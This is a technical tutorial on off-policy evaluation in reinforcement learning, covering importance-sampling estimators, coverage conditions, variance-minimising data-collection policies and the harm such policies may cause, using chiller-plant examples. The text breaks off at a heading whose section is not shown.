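# Choosing a data-collection policy for off-policy evaluation: estimator variance and harm during collection

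## Why measuring a policy by running it takes so much data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision changes the situation for the next. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for every possible action, in each situation. People usually want to know how well a new policy performs before they put it to use, and policy evaluation is the task of estimating this. The policy being tested is the *target policy*, written π. The obvious method is *on-policy evaluation*, which runs the target policy many times and averages the results. *Off-policy evaluation* collects data with another policy, the *behaviour policy* μ, and applies a correction to estimate how well π performs. This is less direct, but people consider it because on-policy evaluation can need an enormous amount of data.

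### A cooling plant as a decision problem

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane tested on two chiller plants, which cool the water that cools a large building's air. Every five minutes the controller reads the *state*, 50 numbers describing such things as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on, and picks an *action*, a setting for 12 controls. The *reward* is minus the energy the plant uses in those five minutes, and constraints protect the occupants' comfort and the equipment. The weather, the people in the building and the machinery then produce the next state, a step called a *transition*.

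A run of $T$ steps is an *episode*, and $T$ is its *horizon*. The total reward of an episode is $G = R_1 + \dots + R_T$. The *value* $v_t(s)$ is the expected total reward from step $t$ onward, starting in state $s$ and following π. The *action value* $q_t(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the action at step $t$ is $a$ and later actions follow π. Action values can rank actions quite differently from the immediate reward. For example, Luo and colleagues' controller learned to make the condenser water colder than the old rules did in some conditions, which uses extra power in the cooling towers but saves more in the chillers. The goal of evaluation is to estimate $J(\pi)$, the average of $v_0$ over the states in which episodes begin.

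Google's data-centre cooling works at the same pace. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that takes a snapshot of thousands of sensors every five minutes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that it is not ordinary predictive control. The distinction hardly matters for evaluation, because one can try to estimate the value of any rule that maps states to actions.

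### The average and its error

Run the target policy for $n$ episodes with total rewards $G_1, \dots, G_n$. The on-policy Monte Carlo estimate is their plain average,

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i .$$

The average total reward over $n$ episodes run under $\pi$ has expected value $J(\pi)$, so it is an *unbiased* estimate. If the episodes are independent and each episode's total reward has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average has variance $\sigma^2/n$ and standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Error Estimates for the Monte Carlo Method* derives both results and shows that cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many trials.

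For large $n$ the error is close to normally distributed, so about 95% of estimates land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Call that half-width $h$ and solve for the number of episodes:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{h}\right)^2 .$$

With σ = 10 and $h$ = 0.5, this gives about 1,540 episodes. Halving $h$ to 0.25 quadruples the number, to about 6,150. A fast computer game can produce either number quickly. In a plant with 100 steps an episode and five minutes a step, one episode lasts eight hours and twenty minutes, so 1,540 episodes take about 530 days of uninterrupted running and 6,150 take nearly six years. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, report that some live facilities return data only once an hour. At that rate, even 1,540 episodes would take seventeen and a half years.

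These figures are somewhat low, for several reasons. Nobody knows σ in advance, so it has to be estimated from the sample, which adds uncertainty when $n$ is small. Episodes in a real plant are also not independent, because neighbouring ones share a heatwave or a holiday week. If the total rewards of neighbouring episodes correlate at 0.3, and the correlation fades geometrically with distance, the number of episodes required rises by a factor of 1.3/0.7, to about 2,860. Often the goal is to estimate the difference between two policies, and estimating it to within ±0.5 when each has a standard deviation of 10 takes about 3,070 episodes of each. Running several plants in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed, and it yields an average over plants that may not resemble one another.

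A plant also changes over 530 days. Luo and colleagues report that heat exchangers foul over months and recover abruptly after cleaning, that sensors drift, and that the software passing commands to the equipment changed several times during the live experiment. They ran each of their two tests for three months, alternating daily between the new controller and Trane's rules and discarding two hours of data after every switch. This gave them enough data to report savings of 9% and 13%, but not to determine which parts of their system produced the savings, because each variant would have needed its own long run.

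### Where the spread comes from

Since $n$ grows with $\sigma^2$, anything that lowers the variance of a single episode's estimate saves episodes in proportion. That makes it worth asking what the variance consists of. For on-policy evaluation it splits into four parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathrm{Var}\big(v_0(S_0)\big) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(q_t(S_t,A_t)\mid S_t\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(v_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\mid S_t,A_t\big) + \sigma_R^2(S_t,A_t)\Big].$$

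The term before the sum is the variance due to the starting state, such as whether the morning is hot or cool. Inside the sum, the $q$ term is the variance due to the policy's random choice of action, the $v$ term is the variance due to the random next state, and $\sigma_R^2$ is the variance due to noise in the reward, for instance from an imprecise meter. The formula unrolls a recursion that *Efficient Policy Evaluation with Offline Data Informed Behavior Policy Design*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, derives for rewards determined by the state and action. The noise term is added here and assumes that the noise is independent of the next state.

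Liu and colleagues show that the variance from the starting state is the same for every behaviour policy that keeps the estimate unbiased. If it makes up 30 of a total variance of 100, no choice of μ can bring the number of episodes needed below about 460, which is 30% of 1,540. Any reduction in that part has to come from the analysis. Luo and colleagues, for example, sorted the hours by outside temperature and building load and compared the two controllers only within the same bucket.

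A behaviour policy has the most control over the spread from random actions. It can take the actions in different proportions, with weights on the rewards to correct for the change, and in favourable cases the action term disappears. It has only partial control over the spread from transitions and reward noise, because it can't change how random the outcome of a given action is. But it can collect more samples of the actions whose consequences vary most and give each sample less weight, much as a pollster interviews more people in the groups whose members disagree most.

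A designed behaviour policy helps only when the target policy randomises. If the target policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state, its action term is already zero, and any time μ spends on other actions is wasted.

### Rare, large outcomes

The square-root rule causes the most difficulty when outcomes are rare and matter a lot. Suppose we want to estimate the probability $p$ that an episode ends in overheating. A standard error of 10% of $p$ requires about $100/p$ samples (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo*, lecture slides). If one episode in a thousand ends in overheating, that means 100,000 episodes, or 95 years of running the plant.

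The same problem can occur when σ is modest. Suppose a policy's total reward is constant except that one episode in a thousand brings a loss of 316. Its standard deviation is almost exactly 10, as in the calculation above, so the formula again gives 1,540 episodes. But a run of that length has roughly a one-in-five chance of containing no loss. The normal approximation behind the 1.96 fails in that case, and the failure can't be detected from the data because every episode has the same total reward. The computed interval would have zero width around the wrong value.

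Statisticians' usual remedy is to sample rare events more often than they would naturally occur and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. In one of Owen's examples, a simulated software project overran 70 days in only 2 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and this kind of sampling cut the variance of the estimated overrun probability by a factor of about 1,200. Those overruns were simulated and did no harm, but collecting more data on overheating in a real plant requires overheating it more often.

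### Three places to get the data

Running the target policy itself is the default. The estimate is unbiased, the method needs no prior knowledge, and it exposes the plant only to the target policy's own risks. Its limit is the amount of data it needs, as the arithmetic above shows. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, mention evaluations that need millions of steps. At five minutes a step, one million steps take nine and a half years.

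Reusing existing logs avoids the expense and harm of collecting new data, and for some purposes those logs are enough. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% in a production data centre from a controller that uses offline reinforcement learning, which learns from logged data. But evaluating a policy π requires estimating what happens when π chooses the actions, and the logs may contain few of the actions it would choose. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from Trane's controller, a deterministic set of rules under which many settings never changed. A model trained on such records often ignored the actions and predicted energy use from the state alone, so it could not predict the effects of a new policy's choices, even though its prediction error on the logs looked good.

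An estimate from such a model has a *bias*, an error that more data of the same kind doesn't remove. If the estimate has a bias of 1, logging ten times as many episodes shrinks its apparent half-width from 0.5 to 0.16 but leaves the bias at 1. Reweighting can correct the mismatch without bias if the logging policy gave every action of π some chance and the records include its probabilities, so Chen and colleagues may be too sweeping when they call this bias uncontrolled and hard to eliminate. Many logs don't meet both conditions, though. Logs from a deterministic controller fail the first whenever π might take an action that the controller never took.

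A simulator can stand in for the plant, but it has a similar weakness, because any mismatch between the two biases the estimate. Chervonyi and colleagues built one that takes about ten seconds to simulate each five-minute step, so the 530 days shrink to 18 on a single machine. They describe their checks of its accuracy as not exhaustive.

The remaining option is to collect fresh data from the real plant with a policy designed to take actions in the proportions that make the estimate most precise. The design requires some prior idea of the action values, which can come from logs. This is safer than estimating from the logs directly, because the estimate comes from the new data. Provided μ still takes every action that π might take, a mistake in the logs makes the design less efficient but doesn't bias the result.

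Running a designed policy to collect data can be dangerous, because the actions that contribute most to the variance may well be the harmful ones, and a design based only on variance does nothing to avoid them. Chen and colleagues warn that such a policy could overheat a data centre, and in their grid-world tests one had a harm score per episode about 1.6 times that of the target policy, π. The total harm could still be lower. If that policy needed only half as many episodes as π for the same precision, the whole evaluation would do 0.8 times as much harm. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the people in charge of the plant can tolerate the worse episodes. Choosing a behaviour policy therefore means weighing the precision it gives against the harm it does during data collection, both per episode and in total.

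## When a reweighted estimate is unbiased

*Importance sampling* is the standard way to correct for a behaviour policy μ that takes actions in different proportions than the target policy π. If μ takes an action twice as often as π would, the rewards that follow it count half as much. The corrected estimate is right on average if a few conditions hold, and the designer of μ has to meet them.

### The importance ratio and two estimators

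The *importance ratio* at step $t$ is the target policy's probability of the action taken, divided by the behaviour policy's:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_t(A_t\mid S_t)}{\mu_t(A_t\mid S_t)}, \qquad \rho_{0:t} = \rho_0\,\rho_1\cdots\rho_t .$$

The product $\rho_{0:t}$ measures how much more likely the episode so far would be under π than under μ. The starting-state and transition probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel, so computing the product requires no model of the plant.

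Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, compared several ways of using these ratios. The *whole-trajectory estimator* multiplies the total reward of an episode by all of its ratios. The *per-decision estimator* multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to the action that produced it:

$$G^{\text{IS}} = \rho_{0:T-1}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R_{t+1}, \qquad G^{\text{PD}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\rho_{0:t}\,R_{t+1}.$$

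Both versions estimate $J(\pi)$ by averaging over $n$ episodes. The per-decision version leaves out the later ratios because an action can't affect a reward that came before it. If μ can take every action that π can, those later ratios average 1, so leaving them out doesn't change the expected value.

Leaving them out usually lowers the variance too. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) proves that each reward's term has a variance no higher than that of the matching term in the whole-trajectory estimator, but notes that covariances between the terms can outweigh this reduction. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that the variance of the whole sum is also no higher, under the extra assumption that weighted rewards and their weights are positively correlated.

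The per-decision estimator also has a recursive form. Start from $G^{\text{PD}}_T = 0$ at the end of the episode and work backwards:

$$G^{\text{PD}}_t = \rho_t\big(R_{t+1} + G^{\text{PD}}_{t+1}\big).$$

### Why the average comes out right

Take a single decision first. Draw an action from μ and record its action value $q$ times its ratio. The expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mu}[\rho(A)\,q(A)] = \sum_{a:\,\mu(a)>0}\mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,q(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) \;-\sum_{a:\,\mu(a)=0}\pi(a)\,q(a).$$

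The sum over all actions is the value of π. The subtracted sum covers the actions μ never takes, and the estimate is unbiased exactly when that sum is zero.

Suppose there are two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$, which π takes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and which earn rewards of 1 and 10. The value of π is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. A behaviour policy that splits evenly has ratios of 1.8 for $a_1$ and 0.2 for $a_2$, so every episode yields either 1.8 or 2.0, and these average 1.9. The variance per episode is 0.01, against 7.29 for running π itself, which yields 1 or 10. (A slightly different split removes the variance entirely.)

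For a longer episode, Liu and colleagues extend the argument by backward induction. The last step is the single-decision case. Now suppose that the estimate from step $t+1$ onward has the correct mean, $v_{t+1}(s')$, in every state $s'$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[G^{\text{PD}}_t\mid S_t=s\big] = \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mu_t}\Big[\rho_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1}+v_{t+1}(S_{t+1})\mid s,A\big]\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mu_t}\big[\rho_t\,q_t(s,A)\big] = v_t(s).$$

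The inner expectation is $q_t(s,A)$ by definition, and the last equality follows from the single-decision result. Repeating this step for each earlier time down to $t=0$, then averaging over starting states, gives $J(\pi)$.

### Which actions the behaviour policy may leave out

The usual condition is *coverage*, which requires the behaviour policy to give some probability to every action that the target policy might take:

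$$\mu_t(a\mid s)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_t(a\mid s)=0 \quad\text{for all } t, s, a.$$

Precup and colleagues make the stronger assumption that μ gives every action in every state a nonzero probability. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states the condition for whole trajectories, requiring that any trajectory possible under π also be possible under μ. Under this version, what μ does in states that π can't reach doesn't matter.

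The single-decision formula suggests a weaker condition, because an omitted action does no damage if its term in the subtracted sum is zero:

$$\mu_t(a\mid s)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_t(a\mid s)\,q_t(s,a)=0 \quad\text{for all } t, s, a.$$

Owen gives this condition for importance sampling in general, and the induction above extends it to sequences of decisions. In the example, collecting data with a policy that never takes $a_2$ gives an expected estimate of 0.9 instead of 1.9. This error does not show up in the data, because every episode yields an estimate of exactly 0.9. If $a_2$ had earned 0 instead of 10, the value of π would be 0.9, and the same data would give the correct estimate with zero variance.

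The weaker condition helps most in problems where many actions lead to no reward, such as a maze with dead ends where only the exit gives a reward. It doesn't help with the cooling plant, where no action value is zero because the plant always uses some energy. It also ensures unbiasedness only for the per-decision estimator. Suppose an episode gives a reward of 5 at its first step, and at the second step μ omits an action that π takes 10% of the time and that has zero value. The remaining action has a ratio of 0.9. The whole-trajectory estimator also applies this ratio to the earlier reward, so it counts that reward as 4.5 instead of 5.

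Relying on the weaker condition is risky because $q$ is unknown, so the decision to omit an action rests on an estimate. If the estimated value of $a_2$ is 0 and the true value is 10, the result is too low by 1.0 however many episodes are collected. An estimate of exactly zero can easily arise from rounding or from setting negative predictions to zero.

Giving $a_2$ a tiny probability under μ avoids the bias but leaves the estimate with high variance. If μ takes $a_2$ with probability 0.001, the ratio for $a_2$ is 100 and its weighted reward is 1,000. The variance is then 137 times what it would be from running π. Over a thousand episodes, there is a 37% chance that μ never takes $a_2$, in which case the estimate is again about 0.9.

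The other danger is that the data can miss harm. Chen and colleagues assign each action in each state a *cost*, a non-negative number for the damage it does, but they state the weaker condition only for rewards. Suppose $a_2$ earns nothing but has a cost of 50, while $a_1$ has no cost, and the target policy's expected cost is 5 per episode. A behaviour policy that omits $a_2$ gives an unbiased estimate of the reward and does no damage during collection. But the estimate of the target policy's cost from the same data is zero, and no reweighting can correct it, because the data contain no instance of the harmful action. This error is serious if the evaluation is meant to decide whether to use π. Full coverage avoids the problem. Owen calls it a "safe harbour" because it works for any quantity one might want to average, including costs.

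### Known probabilities and a policy fixed in advance

The denominator of each ratio must be the probability with which μ actually drew the action. Precup and colleagues require a behaviour policy that is known, depends only on the current state, and is given as explicit action probabilities. The proof does not need the policy to depend only on the current state. A policy that also reacts to earlier events in the episode gives unbiased estimates, provided the controller logs the probability of each action when drawing it. The target policy's probabilities do not need to be logged, since anyone with a copy of π can compute them afterwards.

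If the log lacks μ's probabilities, *Reinforcement Learning* suggests estimating them from the data. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) warns that the reweighted estimate may then be biased. In the two-action example, if μ chooses each action with probability 0.5 but the log records 0.6 and 0.4, the estimate averages 2.0 instead of 1.9. Such errors compound over an episode. If the ratio is 1% too high at every step, the weight after 100 steps is 2.7 times its correct value.

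Safety interlocks can cause the same kind of error. If an interlock overrides some commands, the action the plant carries out no longer has the probability that μ gave it. The simplest solution is to treat the interlock as part of the plant and log the commanded action, which works if the same interlock would be in place when π runs.

Precup and colleagues offer *tree backup*, a method that does not need μ's probabilities. It combines the observed rewards with estimated values for the actions not taken, weighting them by π's probabilities. They proved that its estimates converge to the right values as data accumulate, which is weaker than being unbiased after a given number of episodes.

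The behaviour policy for an episode should also be fixed before that episode starts. The proof averages over every episode μ could produce, so the choice of μ can't depend on how the episode turns out. An operator who discards an episode because the equipment began to overheat, or who decides afterwards which policy an episode counts towards, breaks this condition even if every logged probability is correct.

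### Changing the policy between rounds

People often want to improve μ as data come in, by running a pilot round, re-estimating the action values, redesigning the policy and running again. Owen and Zhou (2020), in *The Square Root Rule for Adaptive Importance Sampling*, work out which properties of the estimate still hold under such changes for importance sampling in general, and their argument applies directly to policies.

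Let $\hat J_k$ be the estimate from round $k$. Once the earlier rounds are over, the policy for round $k$ is fixed, so the proof applies and $\hat J_k$ has mean $J(\pi)$ given all the earlier data. The rounds aren't independent, because the results of one influence the design of the next. But they are uncorrelated. For $k<\ell$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat J_k-J)(\hat J_\ell-J)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat J_k-J)\;\mathbb{E}[\hat J_\ell-J\mid\text{rounds before }\ell\,]\big]=0 .$$

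A weighted average of the rounds' estimates is unbiased as long as each round's weight is fixed in advance, and its variance can be calculated as if the rounds were independent.

Weighting each round by the inverse of its estimated variance can introduce a bias, although weighting by the inverse of the true variance would be the best choice. A round that happens to miss the rare, large outcomes has both a low estimate and a low estimated variance, so it gets too much weight. In the example, 20 episodes of π contain no $a_2$ about 12% of the time. The estimate from such a round is exactly 1 and its sample variance is zero, so its weight is infinite.

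Owen and Zhou recommend weighting round $k$ by $\sqrt{k}$ instead. If the variance of the rounds falls as $k^{-y}$ for some $y$ between 0 and 1, this rule has at most 9/8 of the variance of the best possible weighting, and the user doesn't have to know $y$.

This guarantee does not cover several common practices. Stopping as soon as the estimate looks good makes the number of rounds depend on the results. Some adaptive methods recompute the weights of old samples using later rounds, which Owen notes makes it hard to get unbiased estimates. Adaptation can also make a mistake about coverage permanent, because if a wrong estimate leads the designer to drop an action, later rounds contain no data on that action to correct the estimate.

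### Why unbiased estimates can still be far off

When coverage holds, the ratio at each step averages 1, but its square averages more than 1 unless the two policies agree. If the steps are independent, these averages multiply across steps. With an average squared ratio of 1.1, the squared product over 100 steps averages $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800.

A small difference between the policies can produce a figure of about 1.1, as when the target policy splits evenly between two actions and the behaviour policy splits 65 to 35. After 100 steps, the median episode has a weight of about 0.01, and only about 6% of episodes have a weight above 1. The average weight is still exactly 1 because a very small number of episodes have enormous weights. A typical run contains too few of these episodes, so its estimate is usually too low when rewards are positive.

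Suppose the only reward is a fixed payment of 1 at the end of the 100 steps. Running π gives the exact answer in a single episode. A reweighted estimate with an average squared weight of 13,800 requires about 1.4 million episodes to reach a standard error of 0.1, or about 1,300 years of running the cooling plant. Per-decision weighting helps with earlier rewards by multiplying them by fewer ratios, but a reward at the last step is still multiplied by all 100.

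Variance may exaggerate the difficulty, since a few extreme weights can dominate it. Owen cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that, for generic quantities, the necessary sample size is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log weight under the target distribution. For the 65–35 policy, this is about 110 episodes at 100 steps, with a wide margin around that figure, and about 12,500 at 200 steps. By this measure too, the necessary sample size grows exponentially with the number of steps.

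Collecting data with a policy other than π can still be a good idea. The variance that matters is that of the weighted rewards, so large swings in the weights are harmless if the rewards offset them. With the even split in the two-action example, the squared ratio averages 1.64, yet the variance is a small fraction of what running π gives. A behaviour policy designed around the action values is meant to produce this offsetting. If a policy differs from π for unrelated reasons, the weights vary more but the rewards don't offset the variation.

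Owen also describes a precaution, the *defensive mixture*. At the start of each episode, follow π throughout with probability 0.1, and otherwise follow the designed policy. Then divide by the probability of the episode so far under this mixture:

$$w_{0:t} = \frac{\prod_{k\le t}\pi_k(A_k\mid S_k)}{0.1\prod_{k\le t}\pi_k(A_k\mid S_k)+0.9\prod_{k\le t}\mu_k(A_k\mid S_k)} \;\le\; 10 .$$

Choosing between the two policies once per episode guarantees coverage and keeps every weight at or below 10, however long the episode. Mixing them afresh at every step limits each single ratio to 10, so the limit on the product for a 100-step episode is $10^{100}$. The mixture loses some precision when the designed policy is already very good.

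### Other estimators and what they give up

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. Its per-decision form, with $i$ running over episodes, is

$$\hat J_{\text{W}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\sum_{i}\rho^{(i)}_{0:t}\,R^{(i)}_{t+1}}{\sum_{i}\rho^{(i)}_{0:t}} .$$

A huge weight now appears in the denominator as well, so a single episode can't push the estimate outside the range of the observed rewards. However, the estimate is now biased. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) points out that with one episode the weights cancel, which leaves an unbiased estimate of the behaviour policy's value. In the two-action example with the even split, the expected estimate is 5.5 after one episode, 3.7 after two and 2.06 after ten, against a true value of 1.9. The estimator is *consistent*, meaning that it converges to the true value as data accumulate,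 and Owen and Zhou give the bias as proportional to $1/n$. It also needs full coverage, even for actions that earn nothing. If $a_2$ earns 0 and μ omits it, the weighted estimate is 1 when the true value is 0.9.

Precup and colleagues tested these estimators on 100 random problems with 100 states each. The target policy chose between two actions with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the behaviour policy used either equal or reversed probabilities. The weighted whole-trajectory estimator did much better than the unweighted one. Their weighted per-decision estimator did poorly, which surprised them. This may be because their formula divides by the sum of the weights across all steps, so it gives the average reward per step instead of the total when the two policies are identical. The version above normalises each step separately. Jiang and Li report in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation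 for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) that people regard it as the most practical estimator in this family.

Weighting lowers the variance on most old logs, where the weights vary much more than the rewards, but it can greatly raise the variance when μ is designed for the unweighted estimator. Several papers omit this exception. For the two-action example, Owen's formulas give a lower limit of 2.62 per episode on the weighted estimator's variance in large samples. The even split reaches that limit, while the unweighted estimator has a variance of 0.01 on the same data.

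The *doubly robust estimator*, which Jiang and Li developed for sequences of decisions, keeps the estimate unbiased and uses predictions to reduce its variance. It takes a predicted action value $\hat q$ as a baseline and applies the ratios only to the prediction errors. With $\hat v_t(s)=\sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\hat q_t(s,a)$ and $D_T=0$,

$$D_t = \hat v_t(S_t) + \rho_t\big(R_{t+1}+D_{t+1}-\hat q_t(S_t,A_t)\big).$$

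If the ratios are right, the errors in $\hat q$ cancel on average, and if $\hat q$ is right, the corrections average zero even when the ratios are wrong, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. Suppose the predictions in the example are 1 for $a_1$ and 8 for $a_2$, so the baseline is 1.7. Each episode collected under π then gives an estimate of 1.7 or 3.7, and the variance falls from 7.29 to 0.36. The behaviour policy doesn't change, so collection causes no extra harm.

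| Estimator | Variance per episode, running π | Variance per episode, even split |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 7.29 | 0.01 |
| Weighted (large samples) | 7.29 | 2.62 |
| Doubly robust, predictions 1 and 8 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

As the table shows, the best behaviour policy depends on the estimator, and combining two improvements can be worse than using only one. To stay exactly unbiased, the doubly robust estimator also needs predictions from separate data, such as logs or an earlier round. Bad predictions can raise the variance. Omitting an action biases the estimate unless the prediction for that action is exactly right, so the weaker coverage condition is no longer enough. In long episodes, the products of ratios still multiply prediction errors, such as those caused by random transitions.

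The methods so far all keep the product of ratios in some form. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, get rid of it. They compare how often the two policies visit each state in the long run, $d_\pi(s)$ and $d_\mu(s)$, and weight each single step by

$$\frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_\mu(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)} .$$

Their example is a ring of states where μ mostly moves clockwise and π mostly moves counterclockwise, with the same probability. If that probability is 0.9, the squared product of action ratios averages more than a billion after ten steps. But in the long run both policies visit every state equally often, so the state ratio is 1 and each step is reweighted only by its own action ratio, however long the process runs.

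The state ratio is usually unknown, so the method estimates it from a balance condition. If the state ratios are right, the weighted transitions into any state must add up to that state's own weight. The method searches for the ratios whose worst violation of this condition, over a large set of test functions, is smallest. Errors in the fitted ratios bias the result, and more data doesn't remove that bias if the chosen family of functions can't represent the true ratios. The method also assumes that μ visits every state, and it was built for processes that run indefinitely. In a plant with fixed-length episodes, the ratios would generally differ from step to step. For very long logs that someone else collected, accepting the bias may well be worthwhile, since the unbiased estimators are close to useless there. Someone who can still choose μ has less reason to accept it, because a good design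 can limit how much the weighted rewards vary.

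## Deriving the collection policy with the least variance

An explicit formula gives the behaviour policy that minimises the variance of unweighted importance-sampling estimators. The derivation is short for a single decision, and longer episodes repeat it at every step, working back from the last. The formula holds only for these estimators, and a good baseline greatly changes the best policy.

### One decision without noise

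Draw an action from μ and record $\rho(A)\,q(A)$. Every behaviour policy that keeps the estimate unbiased gives this quantity the same mean, so the policy with the smallest variance is the one with the smallest mean square,

$$\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mu}\big[\rho(A)^2 q(A)^2\big] = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2 q(a)^2}{\mu(a)} .$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a floor under this sum:

$$\Big(\sum_a \pi(a)|q(a)|\Big)^2 = \Big(\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)|q(a)|}{\sqrt{\mu(a)}}\,\sqrt{\mu(a)}\Big)^2 \le \sum_a \frac{\pi(a)^2 q(a)^2}{\mu(a)}\cdot\sum_a \mu(a).$$

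The probabilities μ(a) sum to 1, and the left side doesn't depend on μ. A policy reaches the floor when the two factors inside the middle bracket are proportional to each other, which gives

$$\mu^*(a) = \frac{\pi(a)\,|q(a)|}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,|q(b)|}.$$

Liu and colleagues trace this rule to a 1953 paper by Kahn and Marshall. The rule gives an action more probability if π takes it often or if its value is far from zero.

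Under μ\* every weighted reward has the same size, $\sum_b \pi(b)|q(b)|$, and only its sign can vary. If all the action values have the same sign, the weighted reward is the same for every action, so its variance is zero. In the two-action example, where π takes actions paying 1 and 10 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, μ\* takes them with probabilities 0.9/1.9 and 1/1.9, or about 47% and 53%. The ratios are 1.9 and 0.19, so every episode gives a weighted reward of 1.9.

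The 1.9 in the denominator is $J(\pi)$, the quantity being estimated, so writing down μ\* exactly requires already knowing the answer. In *Behaviour Policy Optimization*, Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025) use the example of estimating the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4, which is about 3 in 100,000. The zero-variance distribution draws only values above 4, and its density has that same probability in the denominator. They instead sample from a wider normal distribution, which isn't optimal but produces far more values above 4.

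The split depends only on the relative sizes of the action values. Someone who knew that the second action's reward is ten times the first's, but knew neither reward, could compute the split and then calculate the value from a single episode. In practice the relative sizes are also guesses, so the formula can only be approximated.

If some action values are positive and others are negative, some variance remains even without noise. Let $P$ be the part of $\sum_a\pi(a)q(a)$ that comes from positive values and $N$ the size of the part that comes from negative ones. The smallest variance under the rule is then $(P+N)^2-(P-N)^2 = 4PN$. Liu and colleagues give an example with values of −10, 2 and 2 and target probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Here $P$ is 1.8 and $N$ is 1, so the variance is 7.2, compared with 12.96 when $\pi$ collects the data.

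Adding a constant to every reward, which is the simplest kind of baseline, avoids this problem. Adding 11 makes the three values 1, 13 and 13, which all have the same sign, so the rule again gives zero variance. Subtracting 11 from the result then recovers the correct value of 0.8.

### Noisy rewards and a three-action example

Suppose action $a$ pays $q(a)$ on average, with noise variance $\sigma^2(a)$. The derivation goes through unchanged with the mean squared reward, $q(a)^2+\sigma^2(a)$, in place of $q(a)^2$:

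$$\mu^*(a)\;\propto\;\pi(a)\sqrt{q(a)^2+\sigma^2(a)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}^* = B^2 - J(\pi)^2,\qquad B=\sum_a\pi(a)\sqrt{q(a)^2+\sigma^2(a)} .$$

Take three actions with target probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, mean rewards of 1, 10 and 10, and a noise variance of 1 for each. The value is 0.6 + 2 + 2 = 4.6. The two variances per episode are

$$\text{running }\pi:\;\; 0.6\times 2+0.4\times 101-4.6^2 = 20.44,$$

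$$\text{running }\mu^*:\;\; \big(0.6\sqrt{2}+0.4\sqrt{101}\big)^2-4.6^2 \approx 2.54 .$$

The policy with the least variance, μ\*, takes the three actions with probabilities of about 0.174, 0.413 and 0.413. An estimate within ±0.5 with 95% confidence takes about 314 episodes under π and about 39 under μ\*. But μ\* takes the two high-value actions in 83% of its episodes, against 40% for π, which is a problem if those actions are harmful.

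The variance of 20.44 consists of 19.44 from the random choice of action and 1 from noise. Under μ\*, the action part falls to 0.28, but the noise part rises to 2.26 because μ\* rarely takes the first action, so each of that action's noisy rewards gets a large weight. The rule that ignores noise, π|q|, removes the action part but raises the noise part to 2.94. μ\* has a lower total variance than π|q| because its noise part is smaller by more than the 0.28 that remains from the choice of action.

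A behaviour policy that isn't quite right has an extra variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu)-\mathrm{Var}(\mu^*) = B^2\sum_a\frac{\big(\mu(a)-\mu^*(a)\big)^2}{\mu(a)} .$$

Because the estimator divides by μ(a), taking an important action too rarely increases the variance much more than taking it too often. Taking the three actions equally often requires no knowledge of the rewards and reduces the variance to 5.24. A policy that takes each of the two high-value actions only 1% of the time has a variance of about 788, nearly forty times that of π. Owen warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance. With a finite number of actions and full coverage, the variance is finite but can still be very large, as in the 1% example.

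The formula is optimal among policies that omit an action only when its probability under π or its mean squared reward is zero, but a policy outside that group can have lower variance. In Liu and colleagues' example with both signs, always taking the third action gives the correct value, 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, with no variance, because the contributions of the two omitted actions, −1 and +1, cancel. Omitting a single action can also work if its reward is random with a mean of zero. Suppose π takes an action 10% of the time whose reward is +5 or −5 with equal probability, and otherwise takes one whose reward is always 1. The formula gives the first action 36% of the draws and has a variance of 1.15, while omitting that action gives the correct value, 0.9, with no variance. Choosing either of these policies requires knowing that the omitted actions' expected contributions sum to exactly zero.

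### From one decision to a whole episode

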